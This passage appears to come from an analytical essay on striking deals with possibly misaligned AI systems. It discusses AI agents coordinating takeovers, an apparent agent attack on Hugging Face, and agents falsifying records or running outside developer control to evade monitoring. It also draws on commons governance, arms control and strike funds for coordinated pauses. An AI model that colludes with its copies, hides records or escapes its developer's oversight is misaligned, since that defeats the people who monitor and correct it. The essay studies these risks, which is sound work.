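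A deal depends on what each side would gain and on whether each can believe the other. These factors roughly multiply, so a better offer can make up for some distrust, but there is no deal if any factor is zero. A negotiator without authority has less to offer and is harder to believe.

| Negotiator | What it could promise | What it could threaten | Whom it can't bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | Small payments | Almost nothing | The model's developer |
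| AI company | Money, computing time, or keeping a copy of the model | Deletion or retraining | Rival companies and its own government |
| National government | Legal rights and enforceable contracts | Shutdowns within its territory | Other countries and later governments |
| States acting under a treaty | The same in all their territories | A shutdown across those territories and an end to chip supplies | States outside the treaty and any that leave it |

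The developer is the most useful negotiator for now, because it controls access to the model. It can also stop others from making deals with the model, for example by training it to refuse. But the public never authorized any company to negotiate on its behalf. A government that took the risk seriously might treat private talks with a misaligned AI as a threat to national security.

Adding parties to a deal gives the negotiators more to offer but can make their promise less reliable. Suppose a payment happens only if the company, the current government and the next one all honour the deal, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. The chance of payment is then about 51%. An AI with a 50% chance of taking over, as in the earlier examples, would still accept a large enough offer. If a fourth such party had to honour the deal too, the chance of payment would fall to about 41%, and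 the AI would reject an offer of any size.

A developer doesn't need humanity's permission to immediately pay a modest sum for evidence of misalignment, so such deals avoid most of this difficulty. A promise not to attempt a takeover is much harder to buy, because people can't verify when they pay that the AI will keep it.

### Whether AI agents coordinate better

AI agents have collective action problems too. Agents at rival firms work for owners with opposed interests, and models from different developers may have different goals. Even a single model may pursue different goals when given different prompts. About 500 agents on OpenAI's message board took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, though they had access to the same messages as the rest.

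Copies of one model may still have an advantage. Suppose ten copies play the threshold game and each knows that the others will reason exactly as it does. Either all of them withhold or none do, and each prefers 7 to nothing, so they all withhold without needing an agreement, penalty or message. People can't count on strangers to reason identically. Agents often can't count on other copies to do so either, because companies give copies of the same model different instructions and information.

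Copies of an AI agent are also easier to turn against each other because they are alike. If a reward for reporting the others would tempt one copy, it would tempt all of them, so people who suspected a plot could approach any copy.

Agents can exchange messages within seconds, and DiGiovanni suggests that future agents may be able to prove their commitments to each other. But a developer can often read those messages, run the same agent thousands of times to see what it would accept, and delete agents that conspire. No employer has had such powers over a union. A developer loses much of this advantage when agents falsify records or run on machines it doesn't control.

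The AI side doesn't need perfect coordination to defeat people who try to withhold something. In the threshold game, people need eight of the ten holders to withhold, so the AI side needs to win over only three.

### How other groups have managed it

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had long shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that they tended to have clear rules about who belonged, a say for members in making the rules, monitors who answered to the members, and penalties that started small and increased. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for named fishing spots and moved over one spot each day. Anyone who took a better spot would meet the fisher whose turn it was, so monitoring took almost no extra effort.

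AI companies meet some of these conditions. Only a few are at the frontier, and they deal with each other repeatedly. But they can't easily see what their rivals are training. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text), partly to establish a shared measure of progress. Independent evaluators working inside companies could help check such figures. The companies still have no agreed penalties, and a new competitor with enough computing power can appear at any time.

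In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a rule for a group like this. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model failed, its developer would pause certain work. The other developers would hear about the failure and pause too. If such a rule had covered the incident in September, OpenAI wouldn't have had to stop alone. Competition law might be an obstacle, because it often forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production.

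Arms control depends heavily on monitoring. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme after joining it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's bases, and they destroyed 2,692 missiles. Even that treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. Inspectors could find the largest data centres as easily as missile bases, but they couldn't tell from outside whether the chips were training a new model or running existing ones for customers.

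The incident channel with China resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They first agreed to limit long-range nuclear missiles nine years later. A similar wait would be dangerously long if Cotra is right that AI systems will probably be able to survive without people within ten years.

Trade unions have the most relevant experience, because a strike works much like the threshold game. Members learn from a ballot how many others are willing to stop work, and they can see at the picket line who has broken the strike. Strike pay reduces the cost of taking part. In its 2023 strike against three American carmakers, the United Auto Workers paid strikers $500 a week and called out only a few plants at first, which made its fund last longer. In the threshold game, suppose a fund covered 2 of the 3 that a holder loses by withholding.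 Withholding would then be worthwhile if each of the other holders had between about a 54% and a 93% chance of joining, a much wider range than before.

Governments could set up a similar fund for AI companies that stopped work, but it would have to be enormous. Replacing one month of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate would take about $5.7 billion, roughly seven times the auto workers' strike fund in 2023. Pausing only training would cost the company less at first, because it would keep earning money from existing models. It would mainly fear that rivals might overtake it during the pause. A law that stopped every company at once would remove most of that risk, so governments would have much less to compensate.
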